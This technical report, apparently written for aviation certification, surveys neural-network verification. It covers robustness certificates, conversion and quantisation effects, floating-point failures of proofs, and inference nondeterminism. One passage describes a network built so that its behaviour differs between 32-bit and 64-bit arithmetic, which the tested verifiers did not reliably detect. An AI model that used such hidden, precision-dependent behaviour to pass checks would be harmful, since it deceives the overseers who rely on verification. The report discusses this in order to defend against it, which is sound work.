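| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Solved |
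|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
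| Vision transformers, photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard its properties are to prove. The tool solved every problem for VGGNet16, where some disturbances affect only one pixel, but fewer than two thirds of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain smooth nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but its properties become harder to prove. On problems made partly with Relusplitter, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 and SuperSimple solved 43%.

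These rates do not estimate how many ordinary inputs a verifier can handle, because the designers often removed easy cases. For the transformers, they dropped images that simple bounds could settle or on which an attack could fool the network. Kaulen's figures for six image classifiers are more informative because they cover complete test sets. His team trained the networks to be easy to verify and allowed the verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% for the worst network.

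Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The number of these errors ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an unfinished prototype. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No other tool refuted them, but the designers of the problem set had already removed the images that were easiest to attack, and ACT made ten errors on other sets. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check, and a certification authority would have good reason to ask for them too.

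### The dispute over small pixel changes

Most robustness certificates for images cover very small changes in pixel values. Mangal and colleagues set out the main objections to these certificates before defending them. Real attackers can put a patch on a stop sign, which changes the image far more than the certificate covers. The certificate also assumes an attacker who can set every pixel separately, which requires full control of the input. Companies deploy models that attacks can fool, and few use certified defences.

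In their defence, they treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement. A model whose answer changes when a person can see no difference is using features that have nothing to do with the object. They also argue that nobody can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A proof that covers changes within a stated δ remains valid whatever attacks people invent later.

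They add that the same methods can cover more realistic changes, for instance by limiting the angle of a rotation instead of the pixel values. Results from the competition support this in principle. In one set of 100 problems, the disturbance is a movement of the camera, and α,β-CROWN proved stability for 93 of them. But the movements are as small as 0.00001 metres. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels that far in about 0.14 microseconds, so guarantees for such small movements are of little use for a runway camera.

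Mangal and colleagues also argue that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy, contrary to a common view. If inputs with different correct labels are always at least 2δ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Leino showed in 2023 that one such classifier is also easy to certify, because m(x)/K is exactly the distance from x to its decision boundary. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make the classifier easy to train.

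Certified training still has large practical drawbacks in later results. Kaulen's standard-width network for CIFAR-10, trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps per value, classified 83.5% of undisturbed test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% as both correct and stable. For changes of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. By comparison, the ordinary 20-layer network in Coakley and Gundersen's experiments averaged 91.2% accuracy. Kaulen also warns that better certified training has limited practical value if verification takes too long.

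The evidence that certified models make whole systems safer is thin. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs for the system, and in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate where they were locally stable. This correlation does not show that a more robust model with the same accuracy would make an aircraft safer.

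The objections are strongest for cameras, where weather and viewpoint matter more than tiny pixel changes. They are weaker for a model like the helicopter weight estimator, whose inputs come from separate sensors with known error limits. A box in which each input varies within its sensor's error limits describes the real disturbance, and a proof over that box is directly useful for LM-12.

### Why proofs around test points do not cover an ODD

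A proof for a test image covers only the images within δ of it, and images in service will almost never be that close. For example, a cloud that dims the scene by 5% lowers a pixel of brightness 200 by 10 steps, which exceeds a two-step limit.

When a network has few inputs, engineers can divide its whole input domain into boxes and verify each one. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, which take a little over a day to verify at one second each. Dividing the helicopter network's 14 parameters the same way gives 10¹⁴ boxes, which take about three million years at the same speed, even if every parameter stays constant over the 25 time steps. Branch and bound can need far fewer boxes because it splits them only where necessary. The 2026 competition included 12 problems that cover the entire bounded state space of a control system with two to six state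 variables, and three tools solved all of them.

Engineers cannot write the ODD for camera images as a set of pixel values. Vidot and colleagues point out that neither text nor modelling techniques can define every appearance of a runway under all weather, light and sensor conditions. A description such as "runways in haze" does not give the exact set of inputs that a proof needs. Developers instead collect images and then have to show that the collection represents the ODD.

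Statistics can partly close this gap. Mangal and colleagues use verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as stable. Testing 10,000 independent inputs drawn from operating conditions estimates this share to within about 1.4 percentage points. If classes are at least 2δ apart, the share is also a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that changes an input by at most δ. When the share is 66%, however, a third of inputs have no guarantee, and conditions missing from the sample remain untested.

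Another option is to run the verifier on every input in service and withhold the output when the check fails. Lipschitz checks are fast enough for this because engineers can calculate K in advance. Every output that passes is the one the model would have given without the disturbance, although it may still be wrong. An attacker can make the check fail, and a landing system that stops giving outputs may be a hazard.

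Requiring stable decisions at every point of the ODD would be too strict. If haze thickens slowly until the runway disappears, each image may differ from the one before by less than δ. If no decision may change within δ, a detector that reports a runway in the first image must also report one in the last. On a domain without gaps, only a constant model, such as f(x) = 0, meets this requirement. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so it passes every stability check even though it is useless. Verified robust accuracy can reveal this problem, because a constant model scores only 10% on ten equally common classes.

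The haze example also violates the assumption that inputs from different classes are at least 2δ apart. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence for that assumption from standard datasets, but as weather gradually worsens, a detector has to change its output at some point. An applicant therefore needs to state where in the ODD the decision may change and require stability everywhere else.

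## Whether the converted program matches the trained model

Engineers usually search for attacks and prove properties on the trained model, but the aircraft runs the inference model. The results apply to the inference model only if conversion preserves the behaviour in question, and every step of conversion can change it.

### From the training framework to the target

The order of the steps varies, and some projects skip pruning or quantisation.

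1. Freezing can go wrong if a part needed only for training stays in place. A dropout layer left on by mistake, for example, keeps switching off neurons at random.
2. Format conversion writes the model to an exchange file, such as ONNX, that other software can read. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that such files omit details like numerical optimisations. Two programs can therefore follow the same file and round differently.
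3. Operator fusion merges neighbouring operations. Multiplying by 0.3 and then by 0.7 becomes one multiplication by 0.21, which is equal on paper but rounds at different points.
4. Pruning deletes weights, usually small ones, so it changes the function itself. Developers often retrain afterwards, which changes the remaining weights too.
5. Quantisation stores the weights, and usually the values passed between layers, with fewer bits. A common choice is 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers.
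6. Compilation produces the machine instructions. The compiler may reorder additions or choose a Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less precise.
7. On the target, low-level routines called kernels do the arithmetic. Different processors have different kernels, which may round differently.

According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), the main implementation objective of the planned standard ARP6983 is semantics preservation, meaning that the target exactly reproduces the model's execution in the training framework. An 8-bit program cannot exactly reproduce a 32-bit model. Developers can still aim for semantics preservation if they prune and quantise the model first, verify the result as the trained model, and require the later steps to reproduce it exactly.

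### A rounded weight and a changed decision

Take a runway detector with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

f(x) = 0.734x₁ + 0.286x₂

It reports a runway when the score is above 0.5. To store the weights as 8-bit integers, an engineer chooses a step of 0.01. The weights are then 73.4 and 28.6 steps, which round to 73 and 29, so the converted program computes

g(x) = 0.73x₁ + 0.29x₂

Two images near the threshold change class:

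| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Score before | Decision before | Score after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.5005 | Runway | 0.4989 | No runway |
| B | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4989 | No runway | 0.5017 | Runway |

If both images show a runway, the conversion changes the decision on A from correct to wrong and the decision on B from wrong to correct. In a test set of 1,000 images where no other decision changes, accuracy stays the same even though two decisions differ. The output error is 0.004(x₂ − x₁), which never exceeds 0.004 in size, so only images with scores within 0.004 of the threshold can change class.

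Quantising the values between layers is harder because their range depends on the input. Engineers usually run a few hundred inputs, called the calibration sample, through the model and fit the step size to the resulting values. If the largest value is 12.7, a step of 0.1 is enough. A single outlier of 127 raises the step to 1, so every ordinary value is rounded ten times more coarsely.

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, suspects this effect in a network that locates objects in photographs. Two tools quantised the network's image-processing front end. The first set each range from the largest value in the calibration sample, and the detection score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. The second used a moving average, and the score did not fall even though this tool quantised more of the network. The two tests used different numbers of images, but Shin considers that difference too small to explain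 the gap.

### How many decisions conversion changes

*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit arithmetic for language models, gives the relation between accuracy and changed decisions on N test inputs:

accuracy change = (errors repaired − errors introduced) / N

Repairs and new errors cancel, and a change from one wrong class to another does not count at all.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured these changes for four image classifiers and a text model, using four widely used conversion tools. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. The image test set had 7,854 photographs, so for each of these image conversions, the true rate of changed decisions on images of the same kind is below 0.04%, with 95% confidence.

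The 8-bit conversions did change decisions. The last column of the table compares two 8-bit programs that the same tool built from the same model, each calibrated on a different sample of 256 images.

| Network | Tool | Changed decisions | Accuracy change (points) | Disagreement between calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet 50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
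| DeiT, a small transformer | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| MobileNetV3, for phones | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | 9.33% |
| EfficientNet B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

The last three conversions would fail an accuracy test, but the first three would probably pass. In the first row, conversion introduced 114 errors and corrected 102, and about 100 other images moved from one wrong class to another. Summers and Dinneen found 20.7% disagreement between training runs on ImageNet. Converting a model well therefore seems to change far fewer decisions than retraining it, although they used a smaller network and different test images.

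The calibration sample matters about as much as the conversion itself. Rebuilding the program from a new sample produces a different inference model, so developers should keep the sample under the same version control as the weights. Rane used each tool's documented default method and expects that careful tuning would reduce the changes.

Even the 32-bit setting needs checking, because TensorRT by default allows a less precise number format inside its 32-bit mode. This changed nine of MobileNetV3's decisions. An engineer who accepts the defaults may not know that the precision is lower.

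Shin kept the converted file and its step sizes the same and changed only the processor. In 32-bit arithmetic, every pair of processors agreed on all 1,000 test images. In 8-bit arithmetic, two processors that used the same integer kernel also agreed on all 1,000, even though they ran different versions of the runtime software. Pairs with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965 images. The kernels sum integer products exactly, so the disagreement comes from the next step, which scales each sum back to 8 bits and rounds it.

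Earlier work had removed such differences between two kernels on one graphics processor by restricting the step sizes to powers of two. When Shin tried this on two different processors, agreement fell from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on the rounding. Shin tested one unit of each device, so the exact rates may not hold for other devices.

Shin also found a much worse failure, in which a Qualcomm accelerator ignored the step sizes in the file and accuracy dropped from 75% to 0.5%. The program compiled and ran without an error message. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because no faulty program can reach the aircraft. Both devices worked well when the manufacturer's own software did the quantisation.

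### Which inputs each check covers

| Check | What it establishes | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs on a test set | Largest difference found | The test inputs |
| Count changed decisions on a test set | Disagreement rate | The test inputs, and statistically others from the same conditions if the sample is independent |
| Test selected inputs near decision boundaries | Whether conversion changes close decisions | The selected inputs |
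| Search for the largest difference | The worst case is at least this large | The inputs the search tries |
| Prove equivalence | The worst case is at most this large | Every input in a stated region, under the arithmetic the proof assumes |

Comparing numerical outputs requires a tolerance, which engineers should set before the test. If they choose a tolerance of 0.05 after seeing a largest difference of 0.03, the test cannot fail. Converting the tolerance into physical units helps them choose it. For a helicopter whose empty and maximum takeoff weights differ by 2,000 kg, an error of 0.001 on the network's output scale is 2 kg. Tests of a classifier should also count changed decisions, because a difference of 0.0016 was enough to change the decision on image A.

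A second, tighter tolerance can reveal faults that are too small to matter on the test inputs but might matter on others. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can shift a sum of 1,000 products by up to about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. Actual rounding errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, so a fault could stay below this limit. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations without trusting the hardware, therefore combines guaranteed limits on rounding error with percentiles of measured errors, and sets both separately for each operation.

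For decisions, the most informative test inputs are those the model barely decides. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantisation as random noise added to the margin m. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

P(decision changes) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The chance is 16% at a margin of one σ and 2.3% at two. In tests of reward models, which score the answers of language models, between 88.9% and 100% of the changes had margins below two σ.

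Rane used the same idea to test conversions. The test used the 200 of 2,000 training images on which the original model had the smallest margins, and rejected a conversion if any of those decisions changed. It rejected all 40 image-model configurations that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set. The same test with 200 randomly selected images rejected 95% of them.

The selected images greatly exaggerate the disagreement rate. For ResNet 50, LiteRT changed the decision on 51 of the 200 selected images, or about 26%, compared with 2.4% of the full test set. The worst MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet conversions also changed decisions that the original model was confident about, so small margins did not predict which decisions would change. An applicant therefore needs to test the selected images to detect a problem and a representative sample to measure its size.

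Engineers can search for the largest difference without limiting themselves to a fixed dataset. Images A and B show differences of 0.0016 and 0.0028, but the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives 0.004. A quantised network is harder to search because its output changes in small jumps and is flat between them, leaving no useful slope to follow. Engineers can follow the slope of the trained model instead, or try random changes. Neither method guarantees finding the worst input.

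### Proving that two networks are equivalent

An equivalence proof limits how much the two networks' outputs can differ for any input in a region. Bounding the difference directly gives a much tighter limit than bounding each network separately and comparing the results. In the two-weight example, both scores range from 0 to 1.02, so comparing the ranges shows only that the scores differ by at most 1.02. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.004(x₂ − x₁), so the scores differ by at most 0.004.

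*ReluDiff* (2020) applies this idea to deep networks through differential verification, which analyses both versions together. The paper reports that tools for single networks had difficulty proving even that two identical networks were the same. *QEBVerif* (2022) is a tool for proving limits on quantisation error.

Like most robustness proofs, many equivalence proofs cover only small regions around chosen inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of equivalence that accounts for the network's confidence and gives guarantees for large parts of the input space. This definition suits pruned networks, but it may leave out the uncertain inputs on which conversion most often changes the decision.

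Differential verification proofs assume that both networks use exact real-number arithmetic, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out. They can cover the effect of rounding the weights once, but not the rounding that happens each time the program runs.

### Proofs that fail in floating point

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this rounding can make a proven property false. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to find either a proof or a counterexample, and proceeded in three steps:

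1. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that its class was stable.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted disturbance that brought the image closest to another class.
3. They made further random changes of up to 0.0000002, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until the running program gave a different class.

In a test of this on 64 images with five implementations of the same layer type, there were false claims in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd implementation accounted for 32 of the 82. All five implementations were correct in the ordinary sense, but each rounded differently and had its own counterexamples.

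Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 82 cases give little evidence of how often ordinary images fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports failures for unaltered test images too. Murray searched three normally trained networks and found no failures for ordinary images at the usual disturbance sizes. The studies examined different verifiers and networks, so the risk probably depends on both.

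Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving stability for disturbances up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the rounding error is smaller than that margin. Murray demonstrated the problem by adding a million to every value in a network's last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so small differences disappear. The altered network still classified 98.33% of handwritten digits correctly, and an existing, formally verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as stable. Murray found real counterexamples for 24 of those approved.

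A malicious supplier could build a network that behaves differently at different arithmetic precisions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built one that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit. Its accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested reliably detected this. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but the result matters to an authority that receives weights from a supplier it does not fully trust.

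Later methods include the program's rounding in the proof. Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the permitted region, and requires the margin to cover this as well as the disturbance. Including rounding lowers verified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.31% for the handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 27.52%, even with extra high-precision measurements that tighten the rounding limits. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing, because the guaranteed rounding limits are too large. Murray's theory covers standard floating-point arithmetic but not fused operators or special accelerators, which Murray leaves to future work, although many embedded systems use both.

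Szász and colleagues note that interval-style bounds are valid for the running program if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. That requires the program's order of operations to be known and fixed.

A verifier can also analyse the program's source code directly. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. They tested eight general software verifiers on 912 verification problems, the largest with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%, so they are not yet usable as the main evidence for a network.

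Integer arithmetic avoids many of these difficulties because integer sums do not depend on the order of addition. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) analyses the quantised network itself, including the operations that round values and clip them to the permitted range. A proof about the quantised network still has to use the target processor's rule for scaling and rounding, because two processors can apply different rules to the same file, as Shin's results show.

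### Verifying before or after conversion

An applicant can either verify the trained model and show that conversion preserves each property, or repeat the verification on the target. The first approach allows the use of the best proof tools, and one proof can serve several aircraft computers, but each property needs its own preservation argument. Cima and colleagues stress that if performance guarantees come from the trained model, the applicant has to understand the effects of both the conversion and the development platform.

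Verification on the target includes the effects of fusion, compilation and hardware without anyone having to model them. Ordinary tests are also quick enough that there is little reason to infer the inference model's accuracy from the trained model's. At 30 images per second, 10,000 images take less than six minutes. The applicant has to repeat the tests for every new processor or compiler setting, but this is mostly automatic.

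A test of the converted program must, however, check its answers as well as whether it runs. In the framework by Gariel and colleagues, runtime verification checks that the model executes on the target hardware, and a separate evaluation measures its performance. If a developer ran that evaluation only on the trained model, the Qualcomm failure would go undetected, because the program ran normally while giving almost entirely wrong answers.

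Attacks and proofs are harder to repeat on the converted program. The program usually provides no gradients, so engineers have to find attacks on the trained model and replay them on the target. They should also try small random changes to each attack, since Jia and Rinard found counterexamples that were specific to one implementation. Proofs about the target's code are infeasible for most networks, so a proof about the trained model needs a bound on the conversion error over the same region, and the model's margin must be large enough that this error can't invalidate the proved property.

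The best approach is therefore to repeat all tests on the target and use preservation arguments only for the proofs. Quantising before verification makes those arguments easier, because only fusion, compilation and hardware can then introduce differences. The proof applies directly if the target reproduces the quantised model's arithmetic exactly for every input. Testing on a dataset gives evidence of this exact match but doesn't prove it.

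Exact reproduction conflicts with another safety practice. Engineers sometimes run the same function on two different kinds of processor, so that a design fault in one does not affect both, and compare the results. Different processors usually have different integer kernels. If two 8-bit detectors disagreed on 4% of camera frames, as Shin's processors did on photographs, a monitor that required identical decisions would raise an alarm about once a second at 30 frames per second. The designers would have to use 32-bit arithmetic, program both processors to round the same way, or compare the scores within a tolerance.

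## Repeatability and drift in operation

Different processors can round a model's calculations differently, but even a single program on a single processor can give different outputs for the same input. Testers usually run each test input once and record the output. That record is evidence about later flights only if the program would give the same output again. Even a program that always gives the same output for the same input can perform worse in service if the inputs it receives or their correct answers change.

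### Three numbers with two sums

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the 64-bit format. The sum of 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.1 therefore depends on which two numbers the program adds first:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 = 0.1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 0.1) = 0

In the second line, the 0.1 disappears because −10²⁰ + 0.1 rounds to −10²⁰. The example is slightly rearranged from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The study also takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different results.

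Adding the same numbers in a fixed order gives the same result every time, so the output varies only if the order changes between executions. A race between the processor's cores can change it. If each core adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, which programmers call atomic addition, the order depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common view among engineers that such races cause the variation in language models, because the calculation that produces an answer normally contains no atomic additions. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives identical bits each time. Some other operations use atomic additions, such as those that add many values into scattered positions of an array, so developers have to check whether their own network contains them.

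The order of addition can also change with the number of requests a server processes together in a batch, because its software divides the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, two groups of cores share it, computing a + b and c + d before adding the results. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to give each row to one group, which adds it from left to right. For the row 0, 10²⁰, −10²⁰, 0.1, sharing gives 0 and adding from left to right gives 0.1.

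The output is then g(x, b), where b is the batch, so the same x and b always give the same output. An operator who records every batch can reproduce every answer, but a user who sees only x gets answers that vary with other users' traffic.

Other conditions on the server have similar effects. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads 100 tokens (short pieces of text) at once and then generates 50 more one at a time. This model groups its sums differently from one that reads all 150 at once. Reusing stored results from an earlier request can also change the grouping. The outputs of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, can vary by more than rounding error. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of subnetworks for a token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

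### Random sampling in language models

Language models' answers also vary by design. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score.

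A fixed seed also makes the draws repeatable, provided that the probabilities are the same each time and each request keeps its own sequence of random numbers. Zhao's team therefore ties the random-number generator to the request. If the generator were tied to a position in the batch, a request that moved to another position when a neighbour finished could receive different random numbers.

Rounding differences remain after the operator has turned sampling off. They matter more in a language model than in a runway detector because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen and therefore all the text that follows.

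### One prompt, a thousand answers

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. At least 92% of pairs of answers therefore differed somewhere.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the number of distinct answers does not measure errors. The study used only one prompt, and its figures would probably differ for another prompt or server.

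The company then replaced the kernels that add up long series of numbers with batch-invariant ones, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the batch caused the variation, since the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same.

The deterministic versions were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the company had improved one kernel. The company had not put much effort into optimising these kernels.

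### Faster methods and adoption

Developers of serving software adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support the same month in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The competing program vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which its *Batch Invariance* page still described as a beta feature in November 2026. The Ascend edition of that page describes a version for Huawei's Ascend processors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they reduce performance only minimally.

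Much of the demand for deterministic inference comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another learns from them. If the two programs round numbers differently, training can collapse. In ordinary service, slower performance has limited adoption. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, the server's total throughput was 56% lower than with eleven ordinary requests, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The paper suggests this may be why operators use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification.

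Newer methods slow inference less. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size instead. Their server processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches padded to 256 places. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but the padding wastes most of the work when few requests are active. To check repeatability, they ran 32 prompts on each of three models, alone and in a batch of 32, and generated at most eight tokens per prompt. They required both the text and the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly. Comparing probabilities can reveal rounding differences long before the text changes. Comparing eight tokens of text alone would be a weak test, since the Feynman answers first diverged at token 103.

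Xin and colleagues fix only the values that make the choice of kernel depend on the batch. Their server took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. They also found that, with SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

The output of a mode labelled deterministic may still depend on conditions that its developers did not control. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires all scores to be bit-for-bit identical, regardless of the batch, how the prompt is divided or whether stored results are reused. The table shows how many pairs of runs met this requirement. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones.

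| Program and mode | Model | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Read at once or generated | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
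| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so the failures on Gemma 3 do not contradict its claims. A user who switches to an unlisted model can no longer rely on that validation. Qin and colleagues add that a bitwise mismatch is not necessarily a bug, and many such differences are too small to change the chosen token.

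Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof of repeatability, which relies on the compiler and graphics processor working as assumed. The proof covers one fixed model, software version and type of hardware, and does not establish that the answers are right.

### Eight runs of one benchmark

Someone who uses a model through its provider's interface cannot choose the kernels or see the batch. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, measured how much results vary in that situation. They used the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to solve each puzzle. An evolutionary search then altered and recombined the programs, occasionally using the model to make further changes.

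The team ran this procedure eight times with the same seed for the search and the same initial programs from the model. The total score ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.86, and 23 of the 120 tasks changed score between runs. In four repeats where the search made no further calls to the model, the standard deviation was 0.19, so the variance was about 1% of that with the calls.

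Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the variation to "provider non-determinism". The comparison supports this if the phrase covers everything that can make the model's replies differ. It cannot show how much of the variation came from batch effects, because the paper does not give the sampling temperature. At a temperature above zero, the replies would have differed even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic.

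The search also had a limit of 900 seconds per task, so a slower machine could try fewer candidate programs and return a different result from the same replies. The runs without further calls had the same limit and hardly varied, so timing on the team's own computers probably mattered little in those runs. To isolate the effect of the provider's arithmetic, the team would have to send identical prompts at temperature zero, record the exact replies and model version, and limit the search by number of steps instead of time.

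### Testing repeatability

A developer who controls the hardware can run more informative tests. Each one repeats the same inputs and changes one condition.

| What the tester changes | Comparison | Likely causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the occasion | Bitwise | A race between cores, uninitialised memory, a hardware fault |
| The load, from idle to the maximum | Bitwise | Work divided according to batch size, timing faults |
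| The inputs processed beforehand | Bitwise | Stored results or internal state left over |
| A restart between executions | Bitwise | Software that selects its kernels at start-up |
| Another unit of the same device | Bitwise | A defective unit, different firmware |
| A different type of device | Within a tolerance | Different kernels and rounding, which are normal |

A bitwise comparison needs no tolerance, so there is no dispute over whether a difference is small enough to pass. It can also reveal a fault before it changes a decision. Testers should compare the raw scores rather than just the decisions, since two executions can make the same decision even when their scores differ.

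Different types of device usually cannot produce bitwise-identical results. *DiFR* notes that checking a provider's work is simple when the model, software and device are fixed, because the checker can run the model once and look for an exact match. Many deployments mix several kinds of hardware and software, so the checker has to allow some difference. The tolerance should depend on how close the scores are to the decision threshold. Image A in the quantisation example scored 0.5005 against a threshold of 0.5, so a variation of 0.001 between runs could change its decision.

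Testers cannot tell from the source code which changes are harmless. Xin and colleagues found that 18 ways of dividing the work in one operation of a Qwen model all gave identical bits. In another case, two versions of an attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 token probabilities.

As with failed training runs, the number of repeats limits what a test can rule out. It takes about 30,000 repeats without a difference to rule out a rate of differing outputs above one in 10,000. This assumes that the repeats sample the operating conditions. A million repeats on an idle computer give no evidence about how the same program behaves when navigation and display software are competing for memory.

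### Embedded processors

A computer on board an aircraft usually processes one camera frame at a time, always of the same size, with a program compiled in advance. No other users share the computer, so the main cause of output variation in language-model servers is absent. Integer arithmetic also helps make results repeatable, as long as the sums do not overflow.

The protection comes more from these fixed conditions than from the type of processor. Thinking Machines Lab points out that servers with ordinary processors also have batch effects. An embedded system can have them too if its software batches frames from two cameras whenever both are ready. The output for the left camera may then depend on whether the right camera's frame arrived in time.

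A variable amount of work does not affect repeatability if the input alone determines it. Suppose a detector finds possible runways in a frame and then classifies them as one batch. A frame with three candidates always produces a batch of three, so the result repeats. If the candidates also come from a tracker that keeps state from earlier frames, the tester has to restore that state before each repeat, or normal behaviour will look like a fault.

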